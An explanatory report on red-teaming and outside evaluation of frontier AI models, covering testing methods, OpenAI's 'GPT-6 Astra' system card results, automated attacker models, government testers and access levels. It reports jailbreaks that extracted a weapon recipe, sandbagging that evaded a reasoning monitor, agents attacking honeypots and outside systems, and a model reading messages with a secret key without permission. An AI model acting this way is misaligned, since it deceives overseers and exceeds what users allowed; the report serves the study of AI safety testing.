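# Red-teaming and outside review of frontier AI models: who tests, when, how results are validated, and whether rivals can test each other

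## What red-teaming is and who carries it out

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system fail. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a large model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, together with any protections its developer has added. It might fail by giving usable instructions for making a weapon, or by taking an action on someone's computer that nobody asked for. The companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, do much of this testing themselves. They also let a small number of outsiders test the models, on terms that vary a good deal.

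The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a red team at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. When the team asked a model how to make a lethal mixture at home, it refused. The testers then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. In both cases the team was testing the model's safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop misuse. Testers call an input that gets past these safeguards a jailbreak.

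### How red-teaming differs from other tests

A benchmark is a standardised test that gives every model the same fixed set of tasks. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Fixed tasks make scores comparable, but once many models score near the top, the test no longer separates them. A red team can adapt its attack to each model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes this as a key advantage over benchmarks.

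A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, often in a field where skill is dangerous, using tools such as benchmarks and expert judgement. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers even harmful requests. They scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this exercise from red-teaming, a term the company reserves for stress tests of safeguards. Refusals hinder a capability evaluation because they hide what the model knows, whereas a red team's task is to get past them.

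In an audit of procedures, the auditor examines the company rather than the model, checking whether the company follows a standard, a policy or its own rules. For example, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on an assessment of their safety practices.

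Reviewers can also examine a developer's argument that its test results show a model is safe enough. A document that sets out this argument in full, with its evidence, for a stated use is called a safety case. OpenAI sought a review of its reasoning for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. A malicious user might retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks, so OpenAI retrained it that way itself to see how dangerous it could become. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so the reviewers spent several weeks examining its methods and evidence instead. Their comments led OpenAI to change the retraining procedure. The company recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the rest.

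Organizations use the term less consistently than these definitions suggest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large developers, defines red-teaming in *What is Red Teaming?* as a structured process for probing systems for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". That includes much of what OpenAI would call capability evaluation. For example, the Forum cites a 2023 project in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours finding out how much Anthropic's model could help a would-be attacker. Readers told only that a company "red-teamed" its model therefore cannot tell whether the testers attacked the model's safeguards or measured its knowledge.

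People also use "evaluation" loosely. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses it for a single test or measurement and "assessment" for the broader judgement, which may also draw on documents and interviews.

One successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search proves much less because the outcome depends on who was on the team, what instructions and tools they had, and how many rounds of testing they did. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating a lack of findings as a sign of low risk, and they cite researchers who doubt that red-teaming gives reproducible results.

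### The life of a model

A developer first pretrains a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably behave as the developer wants. Post-training then shapes the base model for use, partly through further examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it does not. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification.

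During training, the developer saves copies of the model called checkpoints. Outsiders who test before release often work on a checkpoint. The released version may have had more training and may behave differently.

The developer then connects the model to other software, such as a chat interface, content filters and web access. Staff use the system inside the company, and then the developer releases it to customers or the public. In practice these steps overlap. Developers also keep updating their systems after release, and test results from an older version may not apply to a newer one.

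A test matters most when it comes before a decision that is hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run, giving staff access to a model, or releasing it. In their written policies, developers accept that tests can stop them at more than one of these points. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve companies. Nine include conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight for halting development.

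During training, a bad result or an incident can still stop or delay the run. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested at smaller scale, according to a company statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of this kind, though it conceded that safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation remain an aspiration.

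Use of a model by a company's own staff is partly a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from those failures and added monitoring. The episode supports a staged approach, although staff were already using the model when the problems were found. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's precautions into three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before a model moves to the next stage.

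Just before release, a developer can still delay it, add safeguards or restrict who gets access. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

After release, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can still tighten filters, retrain the model or withdraw it. But no developer can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so the last test before publication matters far more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

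### Who does the testing

Developers' own teams usually test a model first, since they have access before anyone else and can test it throughout training. Developers also hire outside experts in particular subjects, such as chemistry or disinformation, to probe the model for a limited period and report their findings.

A few independent organisations do this work as their main business. METR, a non-profit, is best known for measuring "time horizons", the length of task (in the time a human would need) that a model can complete with a given reliability. SecureBio tests what models know and can do in biology. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce, also a non-profit, has agreed to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its makers intend. Apollo Research concentrates on models that might deceive or covertly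 work against their developers. Its current work at OpenAI starts from four claims that it will try to confirm or refute, including that training gave the models no incentive to behave this way, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Some outsiders now work as embedded evaluators, inside a developer and with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026.

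Governments have their own testers. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the larger of the two best-known bodies, says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and access to leading models before their release. It reports that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities.

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical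 weapons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. The article reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Members of the public take part through bug bounties, in which a developer pays people who find and report a weakness. Rival developers sometimes test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

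### History to 2024

The term comes from military exercises in which a red team played the enemy. Computer security specialists adopted it for staged attacks on an organisation's systems to find weaknesses before a real intruder does, and AI developers borrowed it from them. Newer models have long since surpassed every system described below.

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, which it had not yet released. It eventually recruited 41 researchers and professionals from fields including cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. They tested early versions of the model without safeguards and later versions with safeguards still in development. OpenAI summarised the results in GPT-4's system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests. The company said the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation of the risks.

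Microsoft, which planned to build GPT-4 into its products, began testing it in October 2022. More than 20 of its specialists explored the base model. Later, a group of more than 50 attacked Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use GPT-4, in weekly rounds. The second group found risks that the first had missed, although by then it had a list to work from. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that testers need to examine both the base model and the finished application, because many risks appear only in a particular use.

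Automated red-teaming began in the same period. Google DeepMind researchers had one language model write hostile questions for another, while an automated scorer identified the questions that drew harmful replies. This approach appealed because it allowed testing on a larger scale and depended less on the imagination of individual human testers.

The US government became involved in 2023, when leading developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. According to ABC News, the companies agreed to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department, later renamed CAISI, and to follow the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports. In September of that year, companies also began publishing the safety policies that METR later compared. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies.

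The American and British institutes used the new arrangements to test o1, which OpenAI released on December 5, 2024. Before the release, both had access to the model for a limited time and gave OpenAI their findings. They asked the model questions, set it tasks to carry out with software tools, and had scientific experts watch it work. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* concludes that o1 performed about as well as the earlier models used for comparison, except that it was somewhat better at cryptography problems.

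On the American institute's set of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model. The British institute used a different set of 47, most of them private, and o1 did worse there on "apprentice" level tasks, with 36% against 46%. The version tested also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their software to compensate, but said that a version better at using tools might have scored higher on many of the tests. They called their findings preliminary.

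Much of what people still dispute about outside testing was already present in that exercise. Two capable teams with little time examined one version of a model and got cyber results that suggested different conclusions. Anyone designing a better arrangement has to decide who tests, given that insiders have the fullest access and outsiders are more independent. They also have to decide when to test, because a finding that arrives after a company has committed to its next step may change nothing. They need a way to validate results and to test prototypes before a company commits to a full training run, staff use or release. Finally, they have to decide whether to include competing developers, who have the skill to test each other's models and an obvious interest in the outcome.

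## How developers test their own models

In an internal red-team exercise, the team chooses a harm, sets the threshold that would change what the company does, and builds tests. It gets the best performance it can from the model, attacks the safeguards, fixes what fails and tests again. Then it reports to whoever decides what the company will do. OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is a good example because the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several faults in the company's own tests along with the results.

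### Choosing the harm and the threshold

The team first turns what it knows about real attacks into a short list of scenarios. Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties test results to required precautions, OpenAI tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. For cyberattacks, it considered both a malicious user directing Astra to attack something and Astra taking an unauthorised action with no malicious user involved. The scenarios included self-spreading attack code aimed at widely used software and an intrusion into the international financial system costing billions of dollars.

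A list like this fails when the real danger isn't on it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' written safety policies, and none got more than 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet.

The team then needs a threshold for each harm. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards even during development. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that preliminary tests could not rule out this level for Astra, and it tightened security before it had settled the question.

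Words like "many" and "well-protected" leave a lot to judgement, but OpenAI sets numerical thresholds for biology. On a set of virology lab questions, for example, the threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 56%. The thresholds for the most dangerous biological abilities are provisional, and OpenAI concedes that setting them is difficult. Most developers are even vaguer. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve developers a score of 10% or less for setting numerical capability thresholds, and gave none more than 10% for setting numerical targets that their safeguards against misuse must meet.

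### Building the tests and drawing out full ability

Once the team has a threshold, it needs tasks it can grade. One of OpenAI's was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the answers were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published one and exploited that instead.

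OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company therefore built an internal version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ends. Astra's success rate on this version was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. The newer test is the better guide to what Astra can do with a flaw it has not seen before, but the fall from 100% to 31.5% does not measure contamination exactly, because ExploitBench gives partial credit and pools five attempts, whereas the internal figure is a rate of working exploits.

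Tests can also stop giving a useful measure of a model's abilities. OpenAI retired two older cyber tests because its models had saturated them. It also retired a biology test in which the model had to pick out working proteins without being told how many there were. Staff read the transcripts and found that some earlier checkpoints had inferred the number from the name of a setting in the test environment.

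The next task is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. If testers do this poorly, a dangerous model can look safe. For its most demanding cyber test, OpenAI gave Astra source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, and had it attack a widely used browser and an operating system. Human experts supervised but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack. It succeeded against the public version 12 hours later. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. These results bear more directly on the Critical definition than any benchmark score does, although the definition requires "many" targets and OpenAI tested only two.

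Refusals can make a model appear less capable than it is. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well under the 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true score lies somewhere between the two, and OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To test whether it could detect this, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. OpenAI acknowledges that it would therefore probably miss sandbagging if Astra did it unprompted. The experiment is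 not evidence that Astra does so, because it was following instructions.

### Attacking the safeguards

Developers use capability tests to measure how much damage a model could do. They then attack the model and its protections and list the attacks that get through. OpenAI first tested Astra without the filters that surround it in public use. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

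That comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI had other models write the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was likely to score poorly. Half the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which implies that Astra had trained against the source of the other half. The remaining 8.5% also doesn't measure how often an attack would work on the public product, which has further filters.

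The team then attacked the whole system. Its testers could read Astra's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which ordinary attackers can't see. They reran old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations and searched for new ones. The old attacks and their variations produced no working exploits on ExploitBench, but the search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. OpenAI added protections against these. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The budget limits how much a search like this can cover, and OpenAI considers it likely that any model of this type has some universal jailbreaks, which are attack patterns that work on many different requests.

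Jailbreak tests provide little evidence about the second route to harm, in which the model misbehaves without being asked to. This happened recently at OpenAI, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI built a test from the episode. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a honeypot, a tempting target in the surrounding test infrastructure that would let the model get an answer without solving the task.

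GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs when tested without its production safeguards. OpenAI had given the figure as 56% two days before the release. Astra never attacked the honeypot; it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs and otherwise failed without cheating. In a revised version of the test later that month, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in 59.6% of runs and Astra again in none.

OpenAI cautions that a test with two planted targets is limited evidence about anything else, and a result from UK AISI supports this. OpenAI reports in its system card that the institute tested Astra in simulated cyber exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so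 it could behave differently in a real setting.

OpenAI also ran a broader check, replaying about 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking permission.

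### Fixing, retesting and reporting

The list of successful attacks goes to people who can change the model, its filters or its instructions. After making changes, they repeat the attacks. If the attacks now fail, that shows only that the fix stops those attacks, so testers also try variations in case the model has learned to recognise just one wording.

Fixes that tighten safeguards also block legitimate work, and a team that measures only how often its model refuses harmful requests will miss this. For example, security staff often write a harmless demonstration exploit to find out whether a flaw matters. Astra completed only 2.4% of requests for such exploits under its default safeguards, but 92% for vetted users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for cyber defenders.

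At the end of the process, OpenAI's staff write an internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reads it and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who make the decision. The board of directors can reverse their decision. The public gets a summary without the details that would help an attacker. Stelling and colleagues gave this committee structure 90%, the highest score of any developer, but noted that the leaders can decide without the committee.

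The weak point here is how leaders weigh a mixed report. According to Astra's report, its written reasoning gave monitors less evidence than its predecessor's had, but OpenAI released it anyway, arguing that Astra was more likely to respect safety restrictions in the first place. That argument depends heavily on the behavioural tests described above. However, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, and at first it opened the most advanced cyber uses only to a small group of testers.

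### Models that attack models

OpenAI relied mainly on people to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, but now uses manual, automated and mixed methods. Developers still automate mainly because of scale. Anthropic argues that models now have far more possible behaviours than researchers can test by hand.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a model trained specifically to attack the company's other models. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), the model sends a prompt, reads the reply and adjusts its next attempt based on what worked. It learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing. OpenAI uses its attacks both to test new models and to train them to resist. This is efficient, but a model may learn to resist only the attacker it trained against, so OpenAI keeps some attackers out of training.

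Petri, a free tool from Anthropic, looks for a wider range of misbehaviour than GPT-Red, which pursues a particular bad outcome. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a short description of a situation to explore, such as an employee finding evidence of fraud. An AI auditor turns it into a scenario, playing the user and inventing the tools that the tested model can call. The auditor adapts to the model's replies and can rewind the conversation to try another path. A second AI, the judge, scores the transcript so that people can focus on the worst cases. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that, in a trial on 14 frontier models, 111 seed instructions drew out deception, cooperation with human misuse and attempts to undermine oversight.

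This breadth is valuable, but the trial shows what models can be led to do in invented scenarios, not how often they do it in ordinary use. A model may also notice that a scenario is artificial. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make scenarios more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios. In March 2026, Anthropic published a way to measure how easily a reader can tell Petri's transcripts from real use.

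AI judges also make mistakes. In a November 13, 2026 paper, Anthropic warned that they can overlook harmful information, favour long answers and prefer models from their own developer, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A judge may pass an answer that contains harmful content because it also includes a warning.

### What human experts still add

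People are still needed to decide what counts as harm and what a good answer would be. Anthropic's November paper recommends bringing in psychologists, biologists or political scientists, depending on the risk. Kumari notes that a model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing every question about suicide, even though someone in distress may need a sympathetic reply and a route to human support. Experts also supply material that no model could have memorised. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, scientists wrote out procedures they had used in their own laboratories and added realistic errors. Twelve other specialists then took the test to provide a human baseline.

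OpenAI's tests of "dots", always-on assistants that run on Astra, allow a rough comparison of automated and human testing. GPT-Red sent dots 16,600 malicious emails in bulk, then made 2,638 attempts at refining single emails. None succeeded. Human testers, who impersonated colleagues and online services, found weaknesses that the automated tests did not reveal in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the instructions and retested. The human attacks usually took a lot of preparation and were hard to reproduce, and the two groups may not have faced the same version of the instructions.

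Microsoft's red team had reached a similar view by January 2025, when it published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The team found that automation helps testers test more widely, but that people must still supply subject knowledge, cultural understanding and a sense of how a distressed user might react. It also found that attackers rarely need sophisticated mathematics, because simple methods often work. Models were much weaker then, but the dots exercise suggests that testing still needs people.

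### The case for testing in-house

Developers who defend internal testing first cite their staff's greater access. Staff can read a model's full reasoning and the rules behind its filters, so they can see why an attack failed and improve it. The Astra tests give this some support. Internal testers found new jailbreaks, while four private red-teaming firms with more limited access found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The two sets of results may have been judged by different standards, so the contrast is only suggestive.

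Insiders can also start testing early. Kumari reports that in-house tests let a company find weaknesses during training and change its safety measures before release. By the time of Astra, OpenAI had an alignment test that could block even staff from using a model, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In-house testing is faster too, because an employee needs no contract or special account and can report a finding directly to someone with the power to retrain the model.

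Publishing detailed test results can be dangerous. One of OpenAI's internal tests uses 22 targets, and all but one of the flaws in it were unknown to the public. Astra broke into 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. Publishing that test would give attackers a list of unrepaired weaknesses. This is a strong reason to limit who sees the details, but it doesn't show that only employees should see them.

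### The case against relying on it

Critics reply that a developer has a financial and reputational stake in the result. A late finding can delay a product while rivals release theirs. Stelling and colleagues point out that the OpenAI and Anthropic policies they examined allowed each company to judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do, so one developer's lower standard could give another a reason to lower its own. Astra is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI gave its own model the rating that brought the heaviest obligations and accepted delays. But it is only one case, and the account comes from OpenAI.

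Shared blind spots would remain even if nobody felt any pressure. The same organisation imagines the threats, trains the model and designs the tests, so a wrong assumption is likely to affect all three. OpenAI also used its own models to judge some of Astra's behaviour, including whether its reasoning revealed misconduct. Given Anthropic's warning about judges that favour their own developer's models, a second assessment by a different family of models would be useful.

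The last objection is that the company evaluates its own models. It chooses and retires the tests, sets the pass mark and writes the public summary. OpenAI gave sensible reasons for each change it made with Astra and published unfavorable results. But unless someone outside the company can check, readers have to trust that it left out nothing important.

Few developers have promised to allow that. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard, and firm commitments earn more than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%.

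The marks for outside checking were low even by that standard:

| What the policy commits the developer to | Scores |
|---|---|
| Outsiders vet or contribute to its capability tests | No developer above 25% |
| Outsiders repeat its capability tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25%, the rest lower |
| Outsiders repeat its safeguard tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25%, the other ten 0–10% |
| Outside evaluators report without interference | All twelve 0% |
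| Internal auditors review its risk management | Microsoft highest at 50%; seven, including OpenAI, 0% |

These scores measure written commitments, and practice may be better or worse. OpenAI scored only 25% on replication, yet it brought in several outside groups to test Astra. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and some of the policies have since changed. Anthropic, for example, replaced the version in the study in February 2026. SaferAI had itself helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. These caveats do not excuse the zero scores on interference. Even the commitments that scored highest on replicating capability tests let the developer decide whether outsiders would take part.

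## What outside evaluators find and how much access they need

Outside evaluators have found serious flaws in models that the developers' own teams were also testing. In 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which preceded Astra. OpenAI said that it fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with external red-teamers confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks.

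According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), however, UK AISI could not properly test that final version. The article concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This is slightly overstated, because the external red-teamers did test the fix. But OpenAI ran those campaigns and reported the results itself, and the team that had found the flaw was probably best placed to look for ways around the fix.

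The time a skilled team needs to find a universal jailbreak in a model roughly measures the strength of its safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. For biological misuse, the institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. They had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

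A fortyfold increase is a real improvement, but seven hours is still only about a day's work for an expert, and any large developer has the staff for that. So when outsiders find a flaw in a day that a developer's own team missed, the reason is more likely a difference in skills or approach than a lack of effort.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case in which the mix of skills mattered. The American centre, then called CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

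CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. But its team included specialists in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agents, and after further work they built a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time. With less time or only one kind of specialist, the team might have reported both flaws as harmless.

Anthropic worked with the same two governments' testers in 2025. It reported that they found several kinds of weakness, including a universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign its safeguards rather than just block that attack.

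These cases are good evidence that outsiders sometimes find what insiders miss, but they don't show how often, because the developers chose which finds to announce. Nobody ran a control by giving the internal team the same extra time and seeing what it found. Insiders may also sometimes do better than outsiders, as the tests of Astra by OpenAI's staff and four private firms suggested.

The closest thing to a direct comparison of internal and outside reviewers is a review of an argument rather than an attack on a model. In its 2025 pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of causing a catastrophe through harmful actions that nobody had asked for. METR and an internal team that had not written the report both reviewed it. Both accepted the overall conclusion, but METR disagreed with some of the arguments for it.

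The two reviewers' agreement is reassuring about the judgement Anthropic drew from its evidence. But both started from the same report, which Anthropic had written largely from its own tests. If Anthropic had never tested for some kind of behaviour, both reviewers could easily miss it despite reading the report carefully.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Two separate searches of the same system can provide an estimate of how many flaws neither team found, which a shared document can't. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and see what share is marked.

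Suppose a developer's team finds 40 flaws in a model. An outside team searches the same version without seeing the first list and finds 30. Twelve flaws are on both lists. The internal team therefore found 12 of the outside team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws in the system, then its 40 finds are 40% of the total, and the total is 100. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

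40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 are still undiscovered. Neither team could have worked this out alone, because a team that finds 40 flaws can't tell from its own list whether the system has 45 or 400.

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that one team is no more likely to find a flaw the other has found than one the other has missed. Teams that share methods violate this assumption. For example, both teams might use the same attack program, which can find only 50 of the 100 flaws. If they again find 40 and 30, the expected overlap is about 40 × 30 / 50 = 24, and the formula gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different flaws, so they would conclude that four remain, when the true number is 54.

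The estimate is too low because it covers only the flaws that the shared method can reach. It is also too low, though less severely, whenever some flaws are easier to find than others, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. A second team is therefore worth more if it has different training, tools and assumptions. A large overlap in findings suggests that few flaws remain if the teams are very different, but similar teams may overlap only because they looked in the same places.

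The estimate can also be too high if the teams divide the work, with one attacking the filters and the other the model, because they will rarely find the same flaw. If, before the outsiders start, the developer fixes everything its own team found, the overlap will be close to zero and the formula will be useless. Someone also has to decide when two attacks exploit the same flaw, which is often debatable for jailbreaks. The total counts a trivial flaw the same as a catastrophic one.

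I would therefore treat any such figure as a rough minimum

A cautious statistician might still prefer this estimate to having no figure at all. The accounts of the 2025 government tests describe individual finds but omit the counts and overlaps that the formula needs. Developers could supply those numbers without revealing how the attacks worked.

### Three depths of access to a model

Even a fully independent outside team can miss most of a model's flaws if the developer gives it too little access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Their main concern is false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. Better access also reduces false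 positives, where evaluators overestimate a danger, because they can repeat tests and understand the results in context.

Evaluators with no special access can't test a model until its public release, when it may already be doing harm. The public product's refusals and filters hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may leave evaluators with too few replies for a statistically reliable result.

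With black-box access, evaluators send the model inputs and read its outputs but can't see its internal workings. The developer may still provide a helpful-only version, several checkpoints, the model's written reasoning, and the ability to switch filters off. This removes the errors that safeguards cause, because evaluators can tell whether a model is refusing to answer or is unable to. The reasoning may also reveal that a model is holding back. The results still depend heavily on the evaluator's skill at prompting. Nobody can try every input, so a hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger will probably go unnoticed.

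Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals and some ability to change the model. For example, evaluators may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 2% of the time. An evaluator who collects 100 replies has about a 13% chance of never seeing it (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the 2% from a single query, which reduces errors due to chance.

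Grey-box evaluators may also fine-tune the model, training it further on examples they choose. A model that performs poorly when prompted may do much better after fine-tuning, so this reduces the risk that evaluators mistake poor prompting for a lack of ability. Fine-tuning matters most when users will be able to retrain the model themselves.

With white-box access, evaluators can inspect the whole model. They can read and alter its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They can also search for attacks far more efficiently than by guessing, using gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. They may then catch behaviour that no reasonable amount of prompting would reveal, including some sandbagging. But the evidence for this comes from models with public weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried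 these methods on a closed model.

The paper combines these depths with matching amounts of information to form three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Main information supplied | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | System prompt, tools, broad outline of training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal results | Minor updates and low-risk models |
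| AL2 | Grey-box | All of the above, plus detailed test methods and the settings used to run the model | Releases with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | All of the above, plus full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds and staff access rules | Very large jumps in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

Information from the developer also helps evaluators avoid errors. OpenAI once told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which did not let METR check how OpenAI had run its tests. With full reports and transcripts, evaluators can see whether a low score reflects a real limit or a badly designed test. They can also look for signs that a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, a concern that Apollo Research raised about the low deception rates of Anthropic's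 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One kind of access can't fully replace another. A hidden trigger is hard to find from the outside even with complete knowledge of the training data, and white-box tools are of little use to a team with only a few days. Charnock and colleagues allow at least 20 working days at AL1 and AL2 and more at AL3.

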